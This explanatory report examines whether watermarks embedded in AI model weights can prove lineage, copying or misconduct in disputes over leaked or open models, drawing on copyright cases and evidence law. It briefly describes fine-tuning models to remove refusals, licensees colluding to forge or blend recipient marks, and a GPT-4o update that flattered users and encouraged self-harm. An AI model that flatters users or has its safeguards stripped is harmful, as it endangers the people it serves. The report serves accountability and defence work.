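# Model-weight watermarks as evidence: can they support accountability for misused open or leaked AI models?

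## What is a weight watermark, and what would it have to prove?

A weight watermark is a hidden mark that a developer puts into the numbers that make up an AI model, so that the developer can later recognise copies of the model and models that others have built from it. The idea comes from the marking of banknotes, films and music. Engineers have proposed it mainly to protect property, for example by helping a company prove that a model found on a stranger's server is its own. The same proof could matter when someone uses a model to do harm and a court wants to know whose model it was, how it got out and who should answer for the damage. Whether a watermark can support such conclusions depends partly on engineering and partly on the law of evidence.

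### Weights, and what happens once someone has them

Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A language model writes by predicting one word or piece of a word (a "token") at a time, and the last step of each prediction gives an idea of what the weights do. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the step as

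*p*(next token) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a large table of weights, *b* is a list of additional weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The earlier steps use similar tables. Anyone who has the file containing all these tables can run the model and change it.

Many companies keep that file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. Others publish it for download, usually under a licence, which makes the model's weights open. Leaked weights circulate without the developer's permission, through theft or a breach of confidence. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Xu and colleagues recount that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed it was an internal model, supplied under early access, that a business partner's employee had inadvertently made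 public.

Companies that host models for others are another weak point. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, found that a breach in early October 2026 had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. It is unclear from this description whether any usable weights got out, but the breach shows that a model can be held by a company that neither built nor ordered it.

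Once a model's weights are released or leaked, the developer loses most of the usual means of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. Those people can switch off any filter that came with the model, and nobody sees what they ask it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the capabilities of advanced open-weight models only several months behind those of the best proprietary ones.

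Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data and so changing its weights. Most fine-tuning is ordinary adaptation, for instance to a new language or to medical notes, but it can also remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned for this purpose. The best protective training they know of withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent teams attacked it, and they note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. This is a problem for a watermark because the same cheap procedure that makes a model useful to a criminal also changes the weights that carry the mark.

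### Four kinds of trace

Watermarks in films and music already serve two purposes. *Digital Watermarks*, a guide from the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), distinguishes marks that identify the copyright holder from marks that identify the user. Its example of a user mark is a customer's ID embedded in a film from a video-on-demand site. If the film turns up elsewhere, the ID shows whose copy it was.

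The same split applies to models. To make a simple weight watermark, a developer might use a secret key to pick 10,000 of the model's weights and nudge each one slightly up or down, in a pattern also set by the key. Anyone with the key can later check those weights for the pattern. This is white-box detection, in which the examiner inspects the weights. Other watermarks are behaviors, such as a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase. These allow black-box detection, in which the examiner only sends the model queries.

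A recipient mark is a weight watermark that differs for each recipient. If three firms each receive a differently marked file, the mark in a stray copy points to one of them. The standards body MPAI, in its draft requirements for neural network watermarking, describes a mark that identifies both the owner and the customer, and a longer one in which the customer adds an identifier for every end-user. EUIPO tells prospective users that they must build and maintain a tracking database, and a recipient mark is only as useful as the record of who received which file.

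An output watermark is embedded in the text or images that a model produces. For example, a chatbot might slightly favour a secret half of its vocabulary at each word, so that a long enough passage contains a statistically detectable surplus of favoured words. An investigator who has fraudulent emails but no model to examine would want this kind of mark.

Output and weight watermarks are harder to tell apart in open models. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the preference as the model chooses each word. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls that step and can leave the preference out, so *OpenMarkX* (2025) trains it into the weights before release. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds it directly into *W*, the last table in the formula above. The list *b* would be a simpler place to put it, but *OpenMarkX* notes that many open models have no *b*, so an added one is easy to find and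 delete. Both methods change the weights in order to make text recognisable, so they count as output watermarks under Xu and colleagues' classification, which sorts methods by purpose.

An intrinsic trace is one that nobody planted. If two models with supposedly separate histories have almost the same weights in the same places, or make the same peculiar mistakes, they probably have a common origin. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and work that reconstructs family trees of models from their weights alone.

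The technical literature uses the word "fingerprint" for several of these. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, used it to mean an embedded serial number, which for a model would be a recipient mark. Neural network researchers later used it only for intrinsic traces. Then some researchers who train models to respond to secret phrases in a set way began calling their marks fingerprints too, and Xu and colleagues now use the word for both planted and unplanted traces. A paper that reports a robust fingerprint may therefore concern a mark that a developer planted or a trace that nobody planted. The difference matters greatly for evidence because only a planted mark raises the question of who planted it and when.

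It is hard to tell how many developers mark their weights. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten heavily downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and of several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes. They found no mention of any technique for tracing a model's origin. As they point out, a developer may use such a technique without mentioning it in a technical report, and might have reason to keep a secret mark quiet. Still, there is no public sign that most of the models people download today are marked.

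### Lineage, copy and conduct

Petitcolas and colleagues made the modest claim in 1998 that watermarks can supply "some of the evidence needed to prosecute" offenders. Separating three claims, which together connect a harm to the people behind it, helps show how much evidence a watermark can supply when an AI model is misused. The lineage claim is that one model descends from another. The copy claim is that a particular file was the one given to a particular recipient. The conduct claim is that a particular person did the harm.

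An invented case shows how they differ. Alder, a developer, trains a language model that it does not publish but licenses to three firms, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Each firm's copy contains Alder's weight watermark and a recipient mark unique to that firm. Some months later the model appears on a file-sharing site. Someone downloads it, fine-tunes it on transcripts of telephone scams until it stops refusing, and uses it to write messages impersonating a bank's security department. Several of the bank's customers lose their savings. The police seize a rented server holding the altered model, and Alder's engineers find both Alder's watermark and Cedar's recipient mark in the model's weights.

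The watermark is evidence of lineage. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the mark can survive fine-tuning, how rarely the detector reports it in unrelated models, and whether anyone other than Alder could have put it there. Xu and colleagues list five properties that a good mark should have: the owner can extract it reliably, it does not harm the model's performance, it survives modification, outsiders cannot easily find it, and unrelated models do not show it. Their list has no separate entry for forgery, but MPAI's glossary covers the problem under "protocol attacks", in which someone embeds another mark to make the result ambiguous.

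Cedar's recipient mark is evidence for the copy link because it suggests that the leak began with the file Alder prepared for Cedar. But many people may have had access to that file. An employee may have passed it on, as in the Mistral leak. An intruder may have taken it from Cedar, or from a hosting company that Cedar paid to run it. Alder may also have kept a duplicate. The mark narrows the search from three firms to one, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at that firm did wrong.

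The marks give no direct evidence of conduct. Alder wrote them before it handed over the file, and nothing anyone did afterwards added to them. The person who uploaded the file, the person who fine-tuned it and everyone who downloaded it out of curiosity all hold the same two marks. To find out who sent the messages, the police need the rental contract for the server, login records, bank transfers and witnesses. Finer marking would help a little. If Cedar had marked a separate file for each of its users, as in MPAI's longer version, the server might have held one named user's file. That would be a good reason to question the user, and perhaps strong circumstantial evidence alongside other facts, but a thief can steal a file from a user as easily as from a firm.

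If Alder had published its weights instead, everyone would have downloaded the same file, with no mark to identify the recipient. The watermark would then be evidence only of lineage, which is enough in some disputes. Xu and colleagues recall that in 2024 the team behind a model called Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model from which they had derived it, and withdrew it after public criticism. The complaint was about descent and credit, so proof of lineage would have addressed it directly. Lineage may hardly matter in a fraud trial, since a prosecutor can convict the sender of the messages without knowing which company trained the model. A weight watermark is most useful against people who handled the model before the sender did, such as whoever let the file out or broke the terms of a licence.

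### Burden, standard and error rate

Two legal rules and one statistic decide what a match is worth in a dispute.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if neither side proves a fact. If Alder has the burden on lineage and the evidence is evenly balanced, Alder loses on that point.

The standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it accepts a fact. In common-law countries, it ranges from "more likely than not", the usual test in civil cases, to "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials.

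The false positive rate is the share of unmarked models that a test flags as marked. At a rate of one in 10,000, a developer who scanned a million unmarked models on a sharing site could expect about 100 false alarms.

Published error rates are not always comparable, because testers divide by different numbers. MPAI's draft procedure takes a set of unmarked models, makes several marked versions of each, runs the detector on all of them and divides the false positives by the total number of models tested, although only the unmarked models can produce a false positive. With nine marked versions of each model, a detector that wrongly reported a mark in every unmarked model would have an error rate of 10 per cent. A court that wants to know how often Alder's test would report a mark in an unmarked model needs the false positives divided by the number of unmarked models, which in this example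 gives 100 per cent.

Alder may have to prove that the model on the server is descended from its own, or the server's owner may have to prove that it is not. Cedar may face a civil claim over the leak, while whoever sent the messages faces a criminal charge, which has a stricter standard of proof. So lineage, copy and conduct must be considered separately to establish what must be proved, who must prove it, and to what standard.

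## How have courts used watermarks and planted errors in copyright disputes?

Publishers and film studios faced the problems of lineage and copy long before AI developers did. Mapmakers have used hidden marks to show that a rival's map descends from their own, and studios have used them to find out whose preview tape ended up on the internet. Some have taken the results to court. Under US law, a plaintiff who alleges copyright infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. A mark helps prove only the copying. Several plaintiffs whose marks seem to have worked well lost anyway, because they had no enforceable copyright in what the defendant took.

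### Errors that only a copyist would repeat

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct entries, because two people working independently seldom make the same mistake. Correct entries match even without copying, as they would in any two accurate telephone directories for the same town. US courts have reasoned this way since at least *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), in which the Supreme Court treated repeated errors in volumes of law reports as a sign of copying. But both parties may have taken an error from a third source, or made a common mistake independently.

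A publisher can reduce the risk of coincidental matches by planting errors that nobody would make by accident. In *Rockford Map Publishers v. Directory Service Company* (1985), a mapmaker added false middle initials to the names of landowners. The initials spelled out the mapmaker's name when read in order, and they appeared in a competitor's maps. The mapmaker won, though the appeal was mainly about whether its maps qualified for copyright.

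Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, also planted fictitious entries in its white pages to detect copying, but it lost its copyright suit against Feist, a publisher. Feist wanted to combine the listings for 11 service areas into one directory. When Rural refused it a licence, Feist took the listings it needed without consent, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co*. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co* (1991).

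The four fictitious entries make it very likely that Feist consulted Rural's directory. Rural argued that Feist should have collected the information itself, by sending employees door to door or having them telephone people. Employees who did that would not have found subscribers who did not exist. The four entries don't prove that Feist copied each of the other 1,305 matching entries, which could have matched simply because they were true.

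Feist did not dispute this. It argued that a fresh survey would have been impractical, and unnecessary because copyright did not protect the information. The lower courts found for Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which copyright does not protect, and listing them alphabetically was not creative enough to be protected either. Rural therefore lost despite having strong proof of copying.

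Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, used a subtler mark. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a fixed pattern that a reader would not notice, and it alleged that the same pattern appeared in the lyrics Google displayed in search results. Google got the lyrics from LyricFind, which Genius accused of taking them from its site. Genius sued both companies in a New York state court (Genius Media Group, 2019). Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) explains that Genius did not sue for copyright infringement because it did not hold the copyright in the lyrics. Its claims included breach of contract and unfair competition.

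The defendants moved the case to a federal court, which dismissed it, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Genius's claims were preempted, because Congress has barred state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. The bar applies if the work is of a type that copyright covers and the plaintiff asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already grants, such as the right to control copying. Lyrics are the right type of work, and Genius was complaining that someone had copied them. Genius replied that its transcriptions were too unoriginal for copyright to protect, but the court held that the bar extends to works of the right type even when they don't qualify for protection.

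No one had to explain the apostrophe pattern, because when a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would be enough to win. At a trial, estimating how often the pattern would match by chance would have required a large sample of lyrics from other sites. Any particular pattern of 20 apostrophes would turn up about once in a million songs (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576) if typists chose each one's style at random, but their software usually makes every apostrophe curly or every apostrophe straight, and mixtures arise when someone pastes together text from several places. Even a perfect match would not have shown whether LyricFind copied Genius directly or used another site that had done so.

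The ruling matters for a developer who can prove that someone copied its model but may not be able to claim copyright in it. If weights are the type of work that copyright covers, copyright law could also preempt a claim under a licence that merely forbids copying. However, the Second Circuit declined to hold that preemption defeats every contract claim involving copyrighted material, and it recognised that claims based on trade secrets or breach of confidence can survive. Genius had put its lyrics on a public website, whereas Alder, the invented developer who supplied a model privately to three firms, would have a much stronger claim for breach of confidence. A developer of open weights is closer to Genius, although a licence term against using the model for fraud would probably fare better than one against copying it, since copyright gives nobody a right to prevent fraud. The order has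 no precedential effect, so other courts need not follow it.

Accidental errors can also expose copying. In 2021 a partner alerted Meishe Technology, a Chinese maker of video-editing software, to code in Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. According to OFweek's *Code Plagiarism* (2025), a trade-press account, much of the code for Douyin's editing functions matched Meishe's, including function names that Meishe's programmers had misspelled. Misspelling a function name, the label programmers give to a piece of code, doesn't affect how well a program runs, so there was no technical reason for both companies to have the same misspellings.

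Meishe sued companies in the ByteDance group, which owns Douyin. ByteDance refused to hand over its source code, so the court relied on code that experts had reconstructed from the published apps, and found it substantially similar to Meishe's. An engineer who had worked on Meishe's core technology had later joined ByteDance and taken charge of Douyin's audio and video modules, which helped explain the match. Li Liang, a Douyin vice-president, acknowledged that the engineer had reused some code, but put it at less than 4 per cent of Meishe's software and 0.8 per cent of Douyin's. China's Supreme People's Court raised the damages from 26.7 million to 82.7 million yuan. Meishe had demanded 2.27 billion.

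This is the clearest win for a plaintiff among the recent cases. The misspellings were a good reason to investigate because they were easy to notice and hard to explain without copying. It is unclear from OFweek's account how much weight the judges gave them, since the judges also had a much broader comparison of the code. For AI models, the closest equivalent to a misspelled function name is an intrinsic trace, and courts have begun to consider comparisons of such traces.

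### Marks that identify a recipient

Planted errors in a published directory can show only where a rival's text came from. Palladium Music used watermarks that identified each recipient, so it could also trace a stray copy to a particular customer. It recorded karaoke versions of hit songs and sold them to manufacturers, who added on-screen lyrics and put them on discs. In 2000 it asked these customers to sign a licence restricting internet sales. One of them, Tennessee Production Center, refused, but Palladium kept supplying it.

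In November 2002 Palladium found that another company, EatSleepMusic, was delivering Palladium's recordings over the internet. Palladium used watermarks in the files to identify them as recordings it had originally sold to Tennessee Production Center for use on discs. It sued both companies, alleging that they had infringed its copyright in more than 500 recordings. *Palladium Music, Inc. v. EatSleepMusic, Inc* (Briscoe, 2005), a federal appeals court opinion, mentions the watermarks in only one sentence, in the background to the case.

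The defendants attacked Palladium's copyrights instead. A new recording of someone else's song is a "derivative work", and US law protects it only if its maker used the song lawfully. Palladium had never obtained licences from the songs' owners for these recordings. Its 20 certificates of copyright registration created a presumption that its copyrights were valid, but the missing licences overcame that presumption. Palladium lost without a trial, and the appeal did not deal with how EatSleepMusic had obtained files sold to another company.

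In *Digital Watermarking as Evidence*, the lawyer Yuko Noguchi reads too much into one sentence of the court's opinion when concluding that the court seemed to assume digital watermarks were good evidence. The defendants had asked for judgment without a trial, so the court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Palladium. The judges had no reason to doubt Palladium's account of its watermarks, because Palladium would lose even if all of it was true.

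The film industry shows more clearly what happens after a recipient mark is found. Before awards such as the Oscars, studios send voters preview copies called screeners. Grossman's 2005 law article *Screening the Screeners* recounts that the studios' trade association banned screeners in autumn 2003 because it considered them a major source of pirated films. The association soon relented, on the condition that members of the Academy, which awards the Oscars, accepted videotapes and signed a contract to look after them. Many of that season's tapes contained a hidden watermark that identified the intended recipient.

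By January 2004, films from these tapes were circulating online. Most of the leaked titles had gone to Carmine Caridi, an actor and longtime Academy member. According to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), Caridi had for at least three years sent nearly all his screeners, around 60 a year, to Russell Sprague in Illinois. Agents found hundreds of screeners and copying equipment in Sprague's home. The U.S. Department of Justice (2004) stated that the watermarks in seven films posted online all led to Caridi, who admitted sending his tapes to Sprague. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement that April.

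The watermark gave investigators a good place to start, but it did not identify Sprague, who had made the copies, and it could not show whether Caridi had given the tapes away or lost them. That evidence came from Caridi's admission, the search and the guilty plea. The seven matching watermarks were also not necessarily seven independent pieces of evidence. Random detector errors would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong name seven times. But if someone had entered the wrong name in the studios' records of which tapes went to whom, every tape in that entry would have led to the same innocent person.

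Warner Bros. also sued both men over two of the films, *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River*. Caridi never responded, so in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California took the studio's factual allegations as true and entered a default judgment. The judge found that the claim clearly had merit because Sprague had already pleaded guilty to charges arising from the same events.

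The damages came to $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each film. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004), a press release about the award, claimed that forensics had "proved" that Caridi's screener and two camcorder recordings were the source of pirated discs and tapes in more than 21 countries. The release is careless with facts, putting Sprague's arrest in April instead of January and getting the charge wrong. Caridi was absent, so nobody was there to ask the studio how it had traced the copies.

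Caridi would have found some defences difficult because of what he had signed. He had promised to know "at all times, the whereabouts of all screeners" sent to him and not to let them leave his home or office. He had also personally signed for his copy of *The Last Samurai*, so he could hardly claim that it had never arrived. A developer could ask for similar promises. If Cedar had agreed to keep its copy of Alder's model on named machines, and a file with Cedar's recipient mark was found elsewhere, the mark would be evidence that Cedar had broken its promise, even if Alder never learned who took the file.

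A watermark may not identify the leaker when it is unclear who handled the marked copy. In 2015, a piracy group called Hive-CM8 put Quentin Tarantino's film *The Hateful Eight* online a few days before its release. The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Techdirt's *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available*, reported that the FBI and the distributor had used a watermark to trace the leak to a DVD sent to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment. An office assistant had signed for the DVD, and FBI agents were going to Alcon's offices to find out who had handled it.

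Kosove said that the disc had "never touched my hands" and that he had not known of its delivery, according to Global News' *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' screener traced to 'Point Break' producer*. Chew (2015), in *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino's New Film*, quotes the piracy group Hive-CM8 as saying it got the copy "from a guy on the street". The group is anonymous, so its account is weak evidence, but nothing in it implicates Kosove. Business Insider's *The leak of Quentin Tarantino's latest movie has been traced back* reported that there was no evidence that Kosove was involved in the leak and that he was "likely entirely innocent".

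Reports differ on whether the leaked copy had a watermark. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive* described it as a high-quality copy without the watermarks or time stamps associated with awards voters. TheWrap may have meant visible marks, such as a recipient's name across the picture, in which case the reports don't conflict. Either way, newspapers around the world named Kosove in connection with a crime before investigators had established who had the disc after it reached the office.

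A leak from the same awards season shows that a screener can get out without its recipient's help. While working on a television production on a Hollywood studio lot, William Kyle Morarity took screeners of *The Revenant* and *The Peanuts Movie* without permission, copied them to a portable drive and carried them home. The Smoking Gun's *FBI Busts "Dr. Phil" Staffer For Online Pirating Of "The Revenant"* takes these details from his plea agreement. More than a million people downloaded *The Revenant*, which cost its studio well over $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Admits Illegally Uploading Screeners of ‘The Revenant’*. Any recipient marks on those discs would have led investigators to the person Morarity took them from.

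Under US criminal law, such a match does not by itself prove guilt. Grossman points out that a prosecutor must prove the infringement was wilful, and that under the federal copyright statute, evidence of reproduction or distribution is not enough on its own to do so. A watermark may show where the copying began, but the prosecutor also needs evidence of what the defendant knew and intended. Morarity supplied that evidence by admitting what he had done. Kosove made no such admission, and a mark on a disc that an assistant had signed for could not substitute for one.

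### Why nobody tested the marks

These cases give little support to the idea that courts accept watermarks because they have found them reliable. No outcome depended on a detector's error rate. The judges in *Palladium* and *Genius* had to view the facts in favour of the party with the mark. In *Caridi*, one defendant did not appear and the other pleaded guilty. Feist admitted copying and argued that it was entitled to. The ByteDance case came closest to a dispute over technical evidence, but it concerned the similarity of two bodies of code, which the court did not need a hidden mark to assess.

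Defendants had sensible reasons not to challenge the marks. To challenge a detector, a defendant needs experts and probably also access to a method that the plaintiff wants to keep secret. Showing that the plaintiff has no valid copyright can end the case much more cheaply. Kosove's response suggests another reason. He could accept that the disc was meant for him and still deny ever having had it, so he did not need to dispute the watermark. Defendants usually attack the weakest part of the evidence, which with a recipient mark is often the connection between the file and the person.

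The lack of challenge is still some evidence that the marks were accurate. Caridi admitted sending the tapes, Feist did not deny using Rural's directory, and an executive at Douyin conceded that an engineer had reused Meishe's code. In each case, the accused side had good reason to object but accepted at least part of what the marks or errors suggested. Grossman went further and wrote that watermarking the screeners "worked", citing the pirates it had helped to identify and the Academy member expelled as a result.

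That fairly describes an investigative tool, but counting the people caught with it does not give an error rate. A studio that traces a leak to the wrong person will probably discover the mistake and drop the matter, or settle it privately, so court reports will contain more successes than failures. The successes are also few, and a detector that misread one tape in three would still get seven out of seven right about 6 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a test wrongly flags fewer than one unmarked model in 10,000, a developer would need to run it on about 30,000 unmarked models with no false alarms. No copyright case discussed here involved a test close to that size.

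Developers should be especially careful about relying on *Feist* or the Meishe case, because the errors in them were unusually easy to understand. A judge can see the same nonexistent subscriber in two directories or the same misspelled name in two programs. The screener watermarks required more trust because only someone with the right software could read them. A weight watermark would require even more, because the judge would see two files containing billions of numbers and need an expert to explain why a slight pattern in some of them could not have arisen by chance. Even a defendant with no better argument could challenge how the expert reached that conclusion.

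## Who must prove what in a copyright case, and do those rules reach model weights?

Copyright law puts most of the burden of proof on the claimant, the party alleging that someone copied its work. Suppose Elm, a company with no licence from Alder, sells a chatbot that runs on a file carrying Alder's watermark. To win an infringement case against Elm, Alder would have to prove that copyright protects its weights, that it owns the copyright, that Elm's file derives from those weights, and that Elm took protected material from them. The watermark helps mainly to prove that Elm's file derives from Alder's weights.

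### The claimant's burden

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. Rural's telephone listings were not protected because they lacked originality, no matter how certain the copying was. In the United States, the owner of an American work also generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners.

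A watermark that reads "Alder" shows at most that Alder marked the file, not that Alder owns the model. A firm could download someone else's open model, fine-tune it lightly and add its own watermark, and the file would carry that firm's name even though it was almost entirely another developer's work. Employment contracts and training records would be better evidence that Alder made the model.

*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) separates the question of whether the defendant copied at all ("copying in fact") from the question of whether what the defendant took was protected and substantial ("copying in law"). Direct evidence of copying in fact is rare, so claimants usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar.

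Proof of access depends on how the model was released or leaked. If Alder had published its weights, anyone could have downloaded them. If the model leaked in May, Elm could easily have obtained it in June. But if Elm's chatbot was already on sale in April, Alder would need another explanation, such as a connection between Elm and one of the three licensees.

Similarity alone can prove copying if it is so striking that only copying could reasonably explain it. The claimant's case is stronger if the matching material is inventive. A watermark's arbitrary pattern helps in the same way as a mapmaker's planted errors, provided Alder fixed the key before seeing Elm's file. Chambers lists reproduced watermarks among the traces claimants already use to prove that AI developers copied their works.

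Once Alder has shown access and similarity, Elm has to answer. The obvious defence is independent creation, because copyright does not stop two people from separately making the same thing. Elm could produce its training logs, saved intermediate versions of the model, and bills for computing time. Training a large model leaves many such records, so a developer who had none would look suspicious.

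American courts disagree about how far the burden shifts at this stage. Some require the defendant only to produce evidence of independent creation, and the claimant must still persuade the court that copying took place. Others expect the defendant to prove independent creation, and a draft restatement of copyright law that Bersh quotes also refers to a defendant who "proves" it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, Alder loses under the first approach and Elm under the second.

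Alder may also need Elm to provide the suspect weights, since white-box detection requires them. Chambers explains that US courts can order a party to disclose model weights and fine-tuning records if the request is proportionate, and can penalise a party that destroys them. Alder could therefore start with a suspicion based on the chatbot's answers and ask for the weights later.

The last element is copying in law. The court sets aside the parts of the claimant's work that copyright does not protect and compares the rest with the defendant's work. A mark contributes little here, as was true of the four invented subscribers in *Feist*. If Alder's detector finds the mark in 10,000 weights, the result suggests where Elm's file came from but gives little indication of how much of Alder's model survives in the billions of other weights. Comparing the two files directly would be a better way to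 determine that.

Alder would not have to prove that Elm knew about the leak. Infringement is a strict-liability wrong, so a company that bought the model in good faith from a dishonest supplier can still be liable, though its knowledge and intentions affect the damages. Strict liability makes a civil copyright claim much easier to prove than the criminal charges against people who leaked screeners, provided there is a copyright to infringe.

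### Presumptions and protected notices

Courts in most countries treat the person named on a work as its author unless someone proves otherwise. Article 15 of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with about 180 members, requires this if the name appears on the work "in the usual manner". A pseudonym is enough if it leaves no doubt about the author's identity. Article 5 of EU Directive 2004/48, on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, repeats the rule and extends it to holders of related rights, such as record producers.

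A novelist whose name is on the title page therefore does not have to produce early drafts to bring a case. The defendant has to prove that someone else wrote the book. The presumption covers only authorship and the resulting right to sue, so the novelist must still prove that the defendant copied.

In the United States, treaties need implementing legislation to take effect, and claimants rely mainly on registration. Under section 410(c) of the Copyright Act, a registration certificate is "prima facie" evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true, which means it is sufficient until someone rebuts it. This applies only if the owner registered the work before publication or within five years afterwards. Courts can decide how much weight to give a later certificate. Palladium's missing licences rebutted the presumption its certificates had created.

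Chinese courts have applied similar reasoning to watermarks on stock photographs. When Getty Images' Chinese partner sued companies that had used its pictures, the Supreme People's Court accepted the agency's visible watermark, together with the ownership notice on its website, as preliminary proof that it held the rights. A defendant could rebut that proof, but few small businesses could find out who had taken a picture they had used on a web page.

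The weakness of this approach became obvious in 2019, when the agency Visual China offered the first photograph of a black hole for sale under its own label, although the astronomers who made the image had released it for anyone to use with credit. The agency had also labelled pictures of China's national flag, and it apologised after a public outcry. It is easy to add a watermark to someone else's work, so courts that accept one as proof of ownership depend on the defendant to find the true owner.

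US law also protects ownership notices. Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, covers "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or symbols that refer to such information. The section forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without authority, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the information.

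In either case the claimant must also prove that the defendant knew, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. Someone who erases a photographer's name before selling the picture plainly had reason to expect that, but someone who accidentally cuts off the name while cropping the picture to fit a page may not have.

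A claimant can sue under section 1202 without registering the work. Bersh argues that courts have imposed liability without first asking whether copyright protects the work, and considers the section too broad for this reason. Bersh adds that courts have applied the knowledge requirements so loosely that they exclude few claims. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Section 1202 therefore looks like a promising alternative for a developer who doubts that copyright protects its weights.

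### When a licensee disputes the mark

No licensee in the screener cases contested the accuracy of the recipient mark in court. Dutch law gives an idea of how such a dispute might go. In civil cases there, a party may use almost any kind of evidence, and the judge decides how convincing it is. A watermark is therefore admissible, but the licensee can challenge its reliability, its legality or the science behind it.

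A licensee who attacks the reliability of the evidence is questioning how the rights holder handled the mark and the records. The licensee might ask whether the file came from the internet, whether staff gave the right mark to the right customer, or whether a hacker had altered the customer database. Someone may also have obtained the licence under a false name. Suspicion without evidence would probably not be enough, especially if the rights holder checked customers' identities, secured the database and kept the recovered file so that another expert could examine it. An independent company could also do the marking and detection, which would make it harder to accuse the rights holder of tampering.

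The legal objections mostly concern privacy. A mark that identifies a person is personal data, and finding it in a pirated file links that person to possible wrongdoing. The licensee should know about the mark, and the company should collect no more data than it needs. Dutch civil courts have been reluctant to exclude reliable evidence merely because someone obtained it unlawfully. They might be stricter with a company that secretly marked every file it sold, because it would be breaking the law as a general practice. Alder can avoid most of this problem if its marks identify only the companies Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, not their employees.

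The scientific objections apply more directly to AI models. A long mark is very unlikely to appear by chance, but two licensees could produce a false one by working together. They could compare their files to find the marks, which are where the files differ, and averaging the values there might create a mark that points to a third customer. This takes some effort with a film but could be easy with models, because developers often combine two versions of a model by averaging their weights. Alder would need to choose its marks so that no mixture of Birch's and Cedar's resembled Dogwood's.

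A damaged mark raises a different problem, familiar from DNA evidence. A partial DNA profile may be too incomplete to identify anyone but still good enough to rule a suspect out. Dutch forensic scientists once left such results out of their reports, so courts did not hear about DNA that pointed to someone other than the suspect. An expert who recovers only part of a recipient mark should therefore report it, including any part that does not fit the accused licensee.

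The most serious scientific objection is that the claimant may have invented the mark after finding the file. For any picture or set of weights, someone can devise a method and key that produce whatever message they like. The claimant can answer this objection by depositing the method and key with a trusted third party before handing out any copies.

A rights holder can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. The licence might state that, between the two parties, a recipient mark is binding proof that the file was the one supplied to the licensee. A Dutch judge would then have to accept the mark as proof unless the licensee disproved it. Banks have long used similar clauses to make their own records proof of what a customer owes.

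Dutch law treats such a clause as unreasonable if it appears in standard terms and prevents a consumer from offering contrary evidence. A business customer might succeed with the same argument. A court could also refuse to apply a clause based on an unreliable test. Banks can defend their clauses by pointing to the rules and supervisors that govern their record-keeping, but no regulator checks how companies watermark files. Technical standards and certified examiners could partly make up for this lack of oversight.

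The clause also binds only the people who signed it, and only in civil cases. Cedar could agree that the mark identifies its copy, but that agreement would prove nothing against Elm, against a thief or in a fraud trial. Even against Cedar, it would prove only that Cedar's copy got out, not who took it.

Alder might do better with a licence clause that lets it inspect Cedar's access records and premises whenever Cedar's mark turns up in an outside file. The match would then be grounds for an investigation, the use that the screener cases support best. In the Netherlands, a rights holder can also ask a court to hear witnesses before a lawsuit begins, and a watermark is generally sufficient evidence for that request.

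### Are weights a work at all?

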